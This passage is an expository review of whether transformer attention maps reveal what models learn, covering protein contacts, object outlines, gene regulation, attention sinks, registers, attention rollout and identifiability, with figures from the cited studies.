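*Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) compares attention maps with a known structure, the contacts between positions in a folded protein. Biologists had long predicted contacts by lining up many related proteins and looking for positions that vary together, since such positions probably touch. Gremlin, a leading program of this kind, fits a statistical model to the aligned proteins.

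The researchers took all 660 attention maps of the model ESM-1b, one per head, and made each map symmetric, because contact between two amino acids has no direction. They then corrected for the background level of each row and column, which removes bright stripes unrelated to any particular pair. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on just 20 proteins with known structures to estimate from a pair's 660 numbers whether the two amino acids touch. The fitted regression had nonzero weights for 102 of the heads.

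They tested the result on 14,842 other proteins. For a protein with *L* amino acids, they took the *L* highest-scoring pairs of amino acids at least 24 places apart in the sequence and checked how many were real contacts. For ESM-1b, 41.1% were, compared with 39.3% for Gremlin. When Gremlin was limited to the sequences in ESM-1b's training data, its figure was 31.3%.

One could worry that the regression, rather than ESM-1b, learned how proteins fold. This is unlikely with so few labelled proteins, and Rao and colleagues varied the amount of help to check:

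| How they chose and combined the heads | Real contacts among the top *L* pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Single best head | 29.3 |
| Plain average of the best 10 heads | 38.5 |
| Regression on 1 labelled protein | 39.2 |
| Regression on 10 labelled proteins | 40.8 |
| Regression on 20 labelled proteins | 41.1 |
| Regression on Gremlin's predictions for 20 proteins, without known structures | 39.9 |

The result from fitting the regression to one protein depended partly on which protein was used. Over 100 repeats with different proteins, the score had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with 0.3 points with 20 proteins. Still, the contacts clearly come from the attention, and the labels mainly help to find the right heads.

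Finding the informative maps matters because most of the 660 got no weight. In one head, high attention meant that contact was more likely between amino acids close together on the chain but less likely between distant ones. Someone who didn't know the true contacts and took bright cells to mean contact would be wrong about the distant pairs.

Attention is still a good source of contacts. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, ranked heads on 10 labelled proteins and averaged the best ones, without fitting a regression. The main alternative is the Categorical Jacobian, which replaces each amino acid with each of the 19 others in turn and records how the model's predictions change at every other position. This takes about 3,800 runs of the model for a protein of 200 amino acids, whereas the attention maps take one. Attention did at least as well in nearly every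 model that reads in both directions. In ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b, attention was 9 percentage points more precise.

That comparison used 29 proteins that became public after ESM-2's training data was collected and did not closely resemble anything in a current sequence database. Both methods were 30 to 36 points less precise on proteins like these than on an older benchmark. The new proteins may be harder, but some of the earlier success probably depended on the model having seen close relatives of the test proteins. The signal also collapsed in both left-to-right models that Thorstenson tested, so these results may not carry over to models with a causal mask.

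### Right contacts, unknown method

Many researchers have taken accurate contact maps as evidence that protein models find positions that vary together, as Gremlin does. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by renaming the amino acids throughout a family of related proteins, so that every leucine might become a tryptophan and every tryptophan a glycine. Positions that varied together before the change still do. Batra and Keluskar prove that two standard methods based on such variation, including the type Gremlin uses, must therefore predict the same contacts as before.

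After a random renaming of all 20 amino acids, ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original top contacts, averaged over nine proteins. It kept 65.5% when the researchers swapped amino acids only within chemically similar groups. They mostly used the Categorical Jacobian to extract contacts, but ESM-2's own contact predictor, a regression on attention maps like the one for ESM-1b, gave similar results, with 2.8% remaining after the random renaming and 79.3% after the swaps within groups.

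The renamed proteins look like nothing the model has seen, but that is unlikely to fully explain the loss of contacts. Batra and Keluskar measured how improbable the proteins were under the model. This improbability levelled off once they had renamed six kinds of amino acid, while the number of surviving contacts kept falling.

A better objection applies to ESM-2, which receives one protein at a time. It can only use joint variation that it stored during training, and it presumably has to recognise the protein's family from its amino acids to retrieve that information. Renaming the amino acids would therefore make it fail even if it had stored exactly what Gremlin computes. The experiment is stronger evidence about MSA Transformer, which receives the aligned relatives as input. It kept 14.7% of its contacts on alignments where the classical method kept all of them, so it isn't just measuring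 which positions vary together.

### Outlines of objects

For photographs, the known structure is an object outline that a person has drawn. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains an image transformer without labels by making it produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. In the last layer, the classification token's attention often traced the main object well.

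The highlighted region consists of the most-attended patches that together hold 60% of the attention. Its score is the area it shares with the object's true outline, divided by the total area the two cover. The best head of a small DINO model scored 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels and 22.0% for a random baseline. If the region and the object have equal areas, a score of 45.9% means that the region covers about 63% of the object, and 27.3% means about 43%.

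The model trained with labels was still more accurate on ImageNet, at 79.8% against 77.0% for a simple classifier on top of DINO's features. This difference is hard to reconcile with the argument, made in papers such as those on domain generalisation, that cleaner maps explain higher accuracy.

The comparison also depends on the layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) scored every layer of several models in a similar way. Models trained with labels or captions had much worse maps than self-supervised models in the late layers, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. Three other self-supervised methods produced maps about as good as DINO's.

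Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) found in *A^2* that smaller self-supervised models locate objects better than larger ones. They averaged the last layer's heads and measured how much of the attention to the image fell inside a box around the object. On photographs of birds, the figure was 76.7% for a DINOv3 model with 21 million parameters and 57.7% for one with 6.7 billion. The smallest model was the best in each of the five self-supervised families they tested, but the worst in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions.

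Larger models locate objects well, but in layers before the last. In the largest DINOv2 model, attention inside the box peaks at layer 32 of 40. It then falls 12 or 13 points by the last layer, as more attention goes to register tokens, which don't represent any part of the image. A researcher who compared only last-layer maps could easily conclude that the large model had learned less about where objects are.

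The larger model is also much better at telling the birds apart. A simple classifier on the full picture reached 92.8% accuracy on the hardest group of bird photographs with the largest DINOv2 model and 72.7% with the smallest. Rammohan and colleagues therefore use the small model's attention to crop the picture and the large model to classify the crops. They compared several ways of choosing the crops. Spawrious is a second set of pictures, with misleading backgrounds. The numbers are again accuracy on the hardest group, in per cent.

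| How they chose the crops | Birds | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.4 | 25.9 |
| From the centre | 86.3 | 43.5 |
| Large model's attention | 89.9 | 73.8 |
| Small model's attention | 94.4 | 79.9 |
| No cropping | 92.8 | 77.7 |

Most of the birds are near the middle of the picture, so cropping the centre works almost as well as following the large model's attention. Comparing attention only with random crops would have made the maps look far more useful on the bird photographs than they are. On Spawrious, cropping the centre works poorly and the attention maps help much more.

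### What a trivial rule would score

A good trivial baseline uses whatever makes the answer easy to guess, but not what the model is supposed to have learned. The fixed offset in the BERT study and the centre crop are examples. It can be hard to think of the right baseline.

Erdmann, Langner and colleagues (2025), in *What exactly did the Transformer learn from our physics data?*, studied simulated cosmic rays. Each simulation has about 4,000 particles, of which 10% come from known galaxies in a catalogue and the rest are background. They compared the total attention to the particles from the galaxies with the total for an equal number of random background particles. Across 1,000 simulations, the two totals were clearly separate in each of the three heads they show.

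The attention maps seem to match the simulation's record of where every particle came from, but a fixed mask that was bright near the galaxies would also favour their particles, using only their direction. This is because the galaxies are in the same place in every simulation. Each head also concentrates on one region of the sky, as such a mask could. Erdmann and colleagues found with a gradient-based method that direction matters most and that energy also contributes, so the model probably does more than the mask would. How much more is unclear, because the mask was not scored.

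### Gene networks

Biologists want to know which genes control which others. Geneformer is a transformer trained on 30 million cells. Its input for each cell is a list of genes ordered by how active they are, with one token per gene, so an attention weight connects two genes. Researchers have used these weights to draw networks of gene regulation.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared attention weights with experiments on K562, a line of human leukaemia cells, in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed their activity. If attention reflects regulation, the genes with the strongest attention links to the suppressed gene should be the ones that respond.

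Kendiukhov scored this with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen responding gene scores higher than a randomly chosen non-responding gene. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In an example with five genes, two responded, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three did not, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The responder scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a responder and a non-responder, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

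AUROC can be high even when most of the top-ranked items are wrong. In a separate analysis of another model, scGPT, the AUROC for finding regulatory pairs listed in a database reached 0.93. But the database contained only 51 of about 3.7 million possible pairs, so almost none of the pairs in a list of each gene's 100 strongest partners were in it.

In K562 cells, Geneformer's attention had an AUROC of 0.704, about the same as the 0.703 from plain correlation between two genes' activity across cells. Ranking genes by the variance of each gene's activity across cells gave a higher AUROC of 0.881.

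The variance ranking predicts the same responders whichever gene the biologists suppressed, so it contains no information about which gene controls which. It does well because genes with variable activity are more likely to show a change whatever the experimenter does. An attention map could reach 0.704 in much the same way, by giving high weights to genes that respond to almost anything.

Kendiukhov then tested whether attention improves predictions made from such simple facts about each gene. A classifier that used a gene's variance, its average activity and how often it goes undetected had an AUROC of 0.895. Adding the attention weights lowered this by 0.0004, and adding the correlations lowered it by 0.002. With 559,720 pairs of genes in the data, the test would almost certainly have detected an improvement of 0.005.

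Attention's AUROC fell to 0.609 when responders were compared only with non-responders that had similar variance, average activity and detection rate. This is still above 0.5, so the weights may hold a little information about specific pairs, but, as before, adding them to the classifier made no difference.

The results for RPE1, a line of cells from the retina, look better for attention at first:

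| Basis for ranking the genes | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the suppressed gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple facts about each gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these facts | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Attention beats correlation by 0.09 in RPE1 cells, but variance beats both. After matching on the simple facts, attention and correlation score almost the same, at 0.568 and 0.561. Attention's lead therefore seems to arise because it reflects those facts more closely than correlation does, not because Geneformer found regulation that correlation misses. In another experiment on K562, in which biologists activated genes instead of suppressing them, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65.

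Despite these results, the maps may still contain some biological information. Late layers recover regulatory pairs from the database with an AUROC of up to 0.75, and the first layer does somewhat better than chance at finding proteins that interact physically. A gene can also respond indirectly, through other genes, so predicting responses is a different task from finding direct regulation. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control, a case where the same tests do detect known regulation. The results are therefore strong evidence against using attention to predict responses, but weaker evidence that Geneformer has learned nothing about regulation.

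### Decodable and used

Every score so far measures what someone outside the model can decode from a map, not whether the model uses that information. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this distinction, and regard a head that has learned a grammatical relation as an important finding even if the model doesn't always use that head for a later task. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what BERT learned, but it does not support the claim that BERT uses what it learned. Vig and colleagues similarly describe their protein analyses as "purely associative".

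For proteins, there is better evidence that the model uses contacts, because the Categorical Jacobian is an intervention. The largest effects it finds tend to be between amino acids that touch, so the model's predictions do depend on contacts. This dependence may involve parts of the model other than the heads whose maps show the contacts. Removing those heads and repeating the measurement would help settle this.

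Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads in Geneformer by how well each recovered the regulatory pairs in the database, then removed the best ones. The AUROC for predicting responses in K562 stayed at 0.704 without the top 5 or 10 heads, and fell to 0.703 without the top 20 and 0.701 without the top 50. Neither drop was statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a tiny but statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the useful signal is spread redundantly across the network and that the "regulatory" heads have no special role in it.

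The layer that the attention weights came from may explain the odd result that removing random heads mattered more than removing the ones that look regulatory. The AUROC measures how well attention weights predict the responses, and its starting value of 0.704 is for layer 13. If the weights still came from layer 13 after each removal, removing heads in later layers could not have affected them. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly the same. The database's regulatory pairs show up best in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may be too late to affect layer 13's weights, whereas 20 random heads would usually include several early ones.

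The experiment is also weak evidence about Geneformer's own predictions, since the AUROC is calculated from its attention weights. However, removing top-ranked heads changed those predictions 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. Geneformer therefore seems to use these heads, though perhaps for something unrelated to regulation.

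## Why can a bright spot in the map carry little information?

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, but the map shows only the weight. In the running example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the three value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 1. Their contributions to the head's output then have lengths of 0.067, 0.245 and 0.090, so the brightest token on the map contributes least.

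Bright spots that carry little information are common in trained models. A head's attention weights for each query must sum to one, so when the head's output would not be useful, it often puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink whose value vector is close to zero. This leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

After the first layer, each position contains information from many input tokens, so a bright cell may carry little information about the token on its label, even when the value vector is large.

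### Separators, first words and empty background

BERT's input contains a separator token at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. Most of their texts had 128 tokens, including two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

When a separator was the query, more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other separator, so it can have collected very little information from the rest of the passage for other heads to use. Separators also seemed to serve as a fallback when a head's function didn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that attention to separators is a "no-op", an operation with no effect. Their gradient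 measurements also showed that, from layer 5 onwards, slightly changing this attention would barely change BERT's training loss.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the token's value vector to estimate its token's contribution, measuring the length after the matrix that writes the head's output to the residual stream. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so their contributions stayed small. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

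Correcting for vector length makes only a modest difference for many pairs of ordinary words. The lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average. But common words had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. BERT thus reduces the contribution of words like "the" almost entirely through their values, which the map leaves out. Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted more accurate word alignments from a German–English translation model when they used the weighted lengths instead of the weights. However, lengths don't show when two long contributions cancel because they point in opposite directions.

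In models that write from left to right, the sink is usually at the start of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) examines why such models fail when they save memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

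Xiao and colleagues explain that training easily turns the first tokens into attention sinks because they are visible to every later token. These sinks can be indispensable even though they carry almost no information, because removing them shifts their large share of the softmax weight to recent tokens, whose values are not negligible.

A sink also need not resemble the queries that attend to it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a constant that each head adds to every query. The key at the first position matches this constant unusually well, so its score rises for all queries. In texts of 40 tokens, the later tokens gave the first position an average weight of 0.563 in the layers studied. Setting the constant to zero reduced this weight to 0.251, and replacing the first position's code with the second's reduced it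 to 0.017. Erasing the identity of the first word left it almost unchanged, at 0.561. The bright spot at the first word therefore reflects its position code, not the word's importance.

Many models have no such constant and still develop sinks, so other circuits must produce them too. Normalisation seems to be the more general cause. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when they used a sigmoid without normalisation instead of softmax.

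In image transformers, the unexplained bright spots often fall on empty background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that the patches at these spots have final vectors about ten times as long as those of other patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, these patches made up 2.4% of the total and tended to look just like their neighbours.

These patches do carry information, however. Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vector of a single patch. The classifiers identified the type of car in a photograph 85.2% of the time from a long-vector patch, compared with 10.8% from an ordinary patch. They recovered the patch's position less often from long-vector patches (22.8%) than from ordinary ones (41.7%). The researchers suggest that the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A bright patch of sky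 may therefore hold information about the car but very little about the sky itself.

To remedy this, they added registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch. With registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches and the maps became cleaner. On one dataset, the score of an object-finding program that uses the model's features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) achieves a similar effect without retraining by editing the neurons that create the long vectors.

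### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

BERT's separators suggest that a sink contributes nothing, while DINOv2's background patches suggest that it stores something for general use. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, makes low information content part of the definition of a sink. Fesser and colleagues define a sink only by the attention it receives, and distinguish two things it can do. In a null operation, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, the value vector is of ordinary size and the head adds much the same vector to every position. Both produce the same bright stripe down the map.

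The length of the sink's value is their first diagnostic, and a short proof supports it. Suppose the sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, no value is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens together can contribute at most $\epsilon V$, so they can't cancel a large contribution from the sink. The sink's value $v_s$ must therefore satisfy

$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

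If the output has length at most 0.05 and the longest value vector has length 1, a sink that gets 95% of the attention can have a value vector of length at most about 0.105. For a sink that gets half of the attention, the limit is 1.1, which adds no constraint because no value vector is longer than 1. The proof therefore covers strong sinks, but researchers have to measure the value vectors of weaker ones.

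The second diagnostic is the rank of the head's update, a matrix whose rows are the outputs for each query. If one token dominates every row, all the rows are roughly multiples of its value vector, and the matrix has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values of 10, 1 and 1, the ordinary rank is 3 but the stable rank is 1.02, because one direction accounts for nearly all of the update. An ordinary value length combined with a stable rank near one indicates a broadcast.

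They checked the null case on a small task that required one. A single head received 32 random tokens and had to leave some of them unchanged, which meant adding nothing, while making an active update to the rest. Tokens that needed no update gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated first token. The others gave it 1.2%. The first token's value was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Fesser and colleagues then interfered with the trained head:

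| Change to the sink | Error on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove attention to it and rescale the other weights | 0.144 |

The attention map is identical in the first three rows of the table, but the error in the third is about 27 times as large as in the first. These weights could transmit a large update, and the update was small only because the value was so small.

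In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find one token in the sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every position. Both layers gave that token most of their attention, 93% in the first and 97% in the second. When the researchers replaced the token's value in the second layer with the corresponding value from another sequence, the outputs moved in almost exactly the direction the other sequence's token called for, with a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The same replacement in the first layer gave a similarity of 0.16, a difference that could not be seen in the two attention maps. Erasing the first layer's value ruined the result, so that layer mattered, but its stripe did not directly carry the information that reached the output.

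Both kinds of sink occur in DINOv2. The main sink is the classification token in the early layers and patches in the deeper layers. Sinks are concentrated in certain heads, some of which have one for nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads never do. In the largest version, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as in a null operation. Sinks in the deeper layers mostly have value vectors of normal length and produce updates of rank close to one, as in a broadcast.

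Interventions on trained image models supported this division. Setting a null sink's value to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, whereas giving it an ordinary value or removing attention to it disrupted them. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed the final vectors substantially, but replacing it with the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. The shared vector therefore seems to be largely the same for every image in the tested heads.

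Even a broadcast sink may therefore convey little about the input image. This is surprising because Darcet and colleagues found enough information in background patches to identify a car. The two findings are compatible if the head's value matrix passes on mostly the constant part of the patch's vector, or if other heads retrieve the rest. Neither study establishes which explanation is correct.

### What registers and gates change

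Registers mostly move sinks to tokens that the figure doesn't show, which makes the map over the photograph look cleaner. Fesser and colleagues found that in the largest DINOv2 model with four registers, the registers had absorbed nearly all the sink attention. Most of them acted as null sinks, and a smaller group acted as broadcast sinks.

The same thing has happened in robotics. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot policy in which the 12 brightest image cells took 31.9% of all image attention and made the maps unreadable. Its developers added registers and, in every layer, sinks that are not tied to any input. Unlike the extra softmax term in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, these sinks have a learned value, so attention to them still contributes to the layer's output. The new maps follow objects and grippers, and the developers found them useful for debugging. But the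 new maps come from a policy with a changed architecture, so they do not imply that the earlier policy ignored the objects.

Gating lets a head add nothing without attending to a null token. The model computes numbers between 0 and 1 from each query's position and multiplies the head's output by them. Fesser and colleagues trained large image transformers with and without gates and counted the sinks in each image, defining a sink as a token that receives at least half of the attention from at least 90% of the queries. They also tested a separate pathway for shared information, with a penalty that discourages attention heads from carrying it.

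| Model | Null sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 |
| Separate pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9 |
| Gates, separate pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 |

Gates removed the null sinks and greatly increased the number of broadcast sinks. The model with the fewest sinks was the least accurate, so a map without stripes doesn't indicate a better model.

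These numbers come from one training run per model, and the two models with the separate pathway also started from different settings. The loss of null sinks is less certain than the rise in broadcast sinks. If a sink only counts when every query gives it half of its attention, the baseline has just 0.02 null sinks per image, so there is almost no loss to measure, but broadcast sinks still rise from 0.02 to 1.56. Some of the gated model's 3.80 sinks may also contribute very little, because the count relies on the length of the value before the gate acts, and a gate near zero would make even a long value's contribution negligible.

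### Deleting the sink from the picture

Dropping the sink from a striped attention map and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one can hide how much of a query's attention went to the sink. Suppose one query gives weights of 0.90 to the sink and 0.06 and 0.04 to two words, while another gives 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. If the words have values of equal length, the second query takes nine times as much from them as the first, but after rescaling, both rows read 0.6 and 0.4.

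Rescaling also misrepresents what the model would do without the sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested this in models that answer questions about images, which have sinks among the image patches and another in the text. When the researchers edited the keys of the image sinks so that they no longer attracted attention, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21 in four models. Attention to the object the question was about did not change. In an example from *VisiPruner* (2025), the removed image sinks had a total weight of 0.053, and the text sinks gained 0.051. A figure that shows only the image and rescales its weights would instead assign all of the removed sinks' attention to the remaining patches.

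The edited maps nevertheless looked much better. Before the edit, the brightest image patch was never on the target object. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model, but only because the sinks were no longer brighter than the patches on the object. Someone comparing the two maps could easily conclude that the edit had taught the model to attend to the object.

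Removing sinks from the model, and not just from the figure, is not always safe. In Gemma-4, removing them changed the output and did not clear the map. In Fesser and colleagues' null task, removing the sink and rescaling raised the error from 0.019 to 0.144, because tokens that needed no update had to take in ordinary values. It is safer to leave the attention weights as they are and show the sink's share next to the map, or to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector.

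### A position is not an input

Multiplying the attention weight by the value vector accounts for how much the head takes from a position, but that position's vector may contain little from the token that labels it on the map. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimates each token's share of the vector at its own position in BERT by measuring how sensitive the vector is to every input token. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

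The labels still carry some information. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is about six times an even share, and in the last layer a token was the largest single contributor to its own position 70% of the time. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from the last layer's vector in 93% of cases, using a learned linear transformation and a search for the nearest input. A vector can evidently retain a word's identity even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. Attention to the position of "cat" is therefore attention to a mixture that includes "cat", and the map can't show which part of the mixture produced the match.

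The same caution applies to the picture of the train in *Context is Environment*. Unless the head is in the first layer, the weight on the school bus belongs to a position that may also contain information from earlier images in the row.

### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which is meant to trace the attention weights back to the inputs. The method was intended for cases like predicting whether the verb after "the key to the cabinets" is singular, where "key" determines the answer and "cabinets" is a distraction.

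A simplified version has two layers and three tokens: a classification token, "key" and "cabinets". In the first layer, the position of "cabinets" attends only to "key", and each of the other two positions attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.2 of its attention to the position of "key" and 0.8 to that of "cabinets". The second layer's map seems to show the model relying mostly on the wrong noun.

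To allow for the residual stream, rollout first averages each attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix:

$$\hat A=\tfrac12A+\tfrac12I$$

After the first layer, the position of "cabinets" is half "cabinets" and half "key". In the second layer, the classification token takes 0.5 from itself, 0.1 from the position of "key" and 0.4 from that of "cabinets". Its total from the word "key" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, and its total from the word "cabinets" is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The ranking has reversed because half of what the token takes from the position of "cabinets" came from "key". *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes this calculation as multiplying the weights along each path through the network and adding the products. Matrix multiplication does the same calculation for more tokens and layers.

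Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, and the result depends on that assumption. If each position kept 80% of its old vector and took 20% from attention, the totals would be 0.072 for "key" and 0.128 for "cabinets", so the distracting word would again have the larger total. The right proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors, which rollout ignores. Rollout also treats each attention weight as the proportion of information transferred, so a null sink counts as a major source of information, just as it does in the raw map. It averages the heads and leaves out the feed-forward blocks as well.

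Attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's other method, limits each path to its smallest weight instead of multiplying the weights. In the example, "key" gets 0.1 through its own position and 0.4 through the position of "cabinets", for a total of 0.5, while "cabinets" gets 0.4. These scores don't have to sum to one, because the method doesn't divide a fixed total among the inputs.

They tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicted the verb's number with 96% accuracy. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, where little mixing has taken place, raw attention's correlation was 0.69.

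The advantage nearly disappeared in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, where the correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema never tested their methods against judgements of relevance made independently of the model.

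Rollout is less suitable for models with a causal mask, as Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn. For example, suppose each of three tokens attends evenly to itself and every token before it, with the same weights in two layers. At the third position, rollout gives the first token a score of 0.32 and the second 0.24, although the third position attends to them equally. The first token scores higher because the second position also attends to it. Over many layers, this can make the start of a text look important in any model that generates text from left to right.

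### How rollout compares now

Rollout, like a raw attention map, produces the same map whichever answer you want to explain. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with relevance propagated back from the output to produce a separate map for each possible answer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists several later methods that add gradients to rollout, and describes rollout itself as empirically motivated without a theoretical justification.

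Recent comparisons mostly favour the newer methods. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed image patches one at a time, starting with either those a method marked as most important or those it marked as least important. A good method should produce a large difference between the two orders. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, while three methods that use gradients or propagate relevance scored between 0.34 and 0.38. On Pascal VOC, another image dataset, rollout scored 0.15 and the others between 0.40 and 0.46. One of the three was the paper's own method, but the two older ones also outperformed rollout.

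The gap is smaller in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which compares eight methods on models that reason about images. For correctly answered questions, the researchers restored parts of the image in order of importance. Rollout scored 0.541 on one test, and the other methods scored between 0.493 and 0.603.

Sometimes rollout does better than other methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) studied a small transformer that inspects products for defects. In a test that deleted the regions each method marked as important, rollout scored 0.221 (lower is better), while Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random ranking at 0.480. On a second dataset of defects, however, rollout lost to RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes, so the best method depends on the data as well as the model.

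Some of these rankings may also depend on how faithfulness is measured. *HiLRP* (2026) finds that a widely used measure can't separate good methods from bad ones on modern image transformers, because these models tolerate missing patches so well that deleting an important region barely changes the output. It also points out that rollout is undefined for hierarchical image transformers, because they merge patches along the way and the attention matrices of successive layers no longer line up.

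### Different weights with the same output

Many sets of weights can produce the same output, which is also a reason not to read too much into exact weights. If the tokens in the running example have the single numbers 10, 20 and 30 as their values, the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give an output of about 14.2. So do the weights 0.765, 0.045 and 0.190. In the second set, the second token has lost most of its weight and now has less than the third, but because the output is the same, the change can't affect anything later in the network.

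Brunner and colleagues prove that different attention weights can give exactly the same output whenever a sequence has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. A value vector in BERT has 64 entries, so in texts of 66 tokens or more, infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to one give the same output. Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removes the peak of attention to separators in the middle layers, which is consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators contribute little.

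Effective attention is hard to read as a map because some of its weights can be negative. The proof also treats the weights as freely chosen, whereas a head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues largely ignored this constraint, and proposes variants whose weights are easier to determine from the output, with no loss of accuracy on text classification. The original result still undermines the common inference that if a head's output is right for the task, no other weights would have worked.

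### Different patterns for the same task

Trained models use this kind of freedom. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examines transformers trained on balanced brackets of several types, such as "( [ ] )". To know which bracket can close next, you have to find the most recent one still open. Programmers normally do this with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Earlier work had described a corresponding attention pattern, in which each position attends to the last open bracket. But the second-layer attention patterns of trained two-layer models typically did not match it.

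The paper explains this with a balance condition. Roughly, a pair of brackets that has already closed should not affect the next prediction, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. Many combinations of weights and values make them cancel. Suppose the text so far is "( ) [". A head could give the three brackets weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with the value of ")" equal and opposite to that of "(". It could also give them weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with the value of ")" still opposite to that of "(" but three times as long. In both cases the round brackets cancel and only "[" affects the output, although no bracket has a smaller weight.

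A researcher who looked for the stack pattern in either map would not find it and might conclude that the model had not learned how brackets nest. The "myopic" methods in the title are those that examine one part of a network in isolation, such as the attention pattern of a single layer. In these models, the pattern is informative only when examined together with the values it multiplies and the layers around it.

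## If the attention were different, would the answer change?

If an attention map explains a prediction, changing the attention weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models that classify text and answer questions about it, and concluded that attention mostly fails as an explanation. Their paper started a debate about the experiments and what counts as an explanation.

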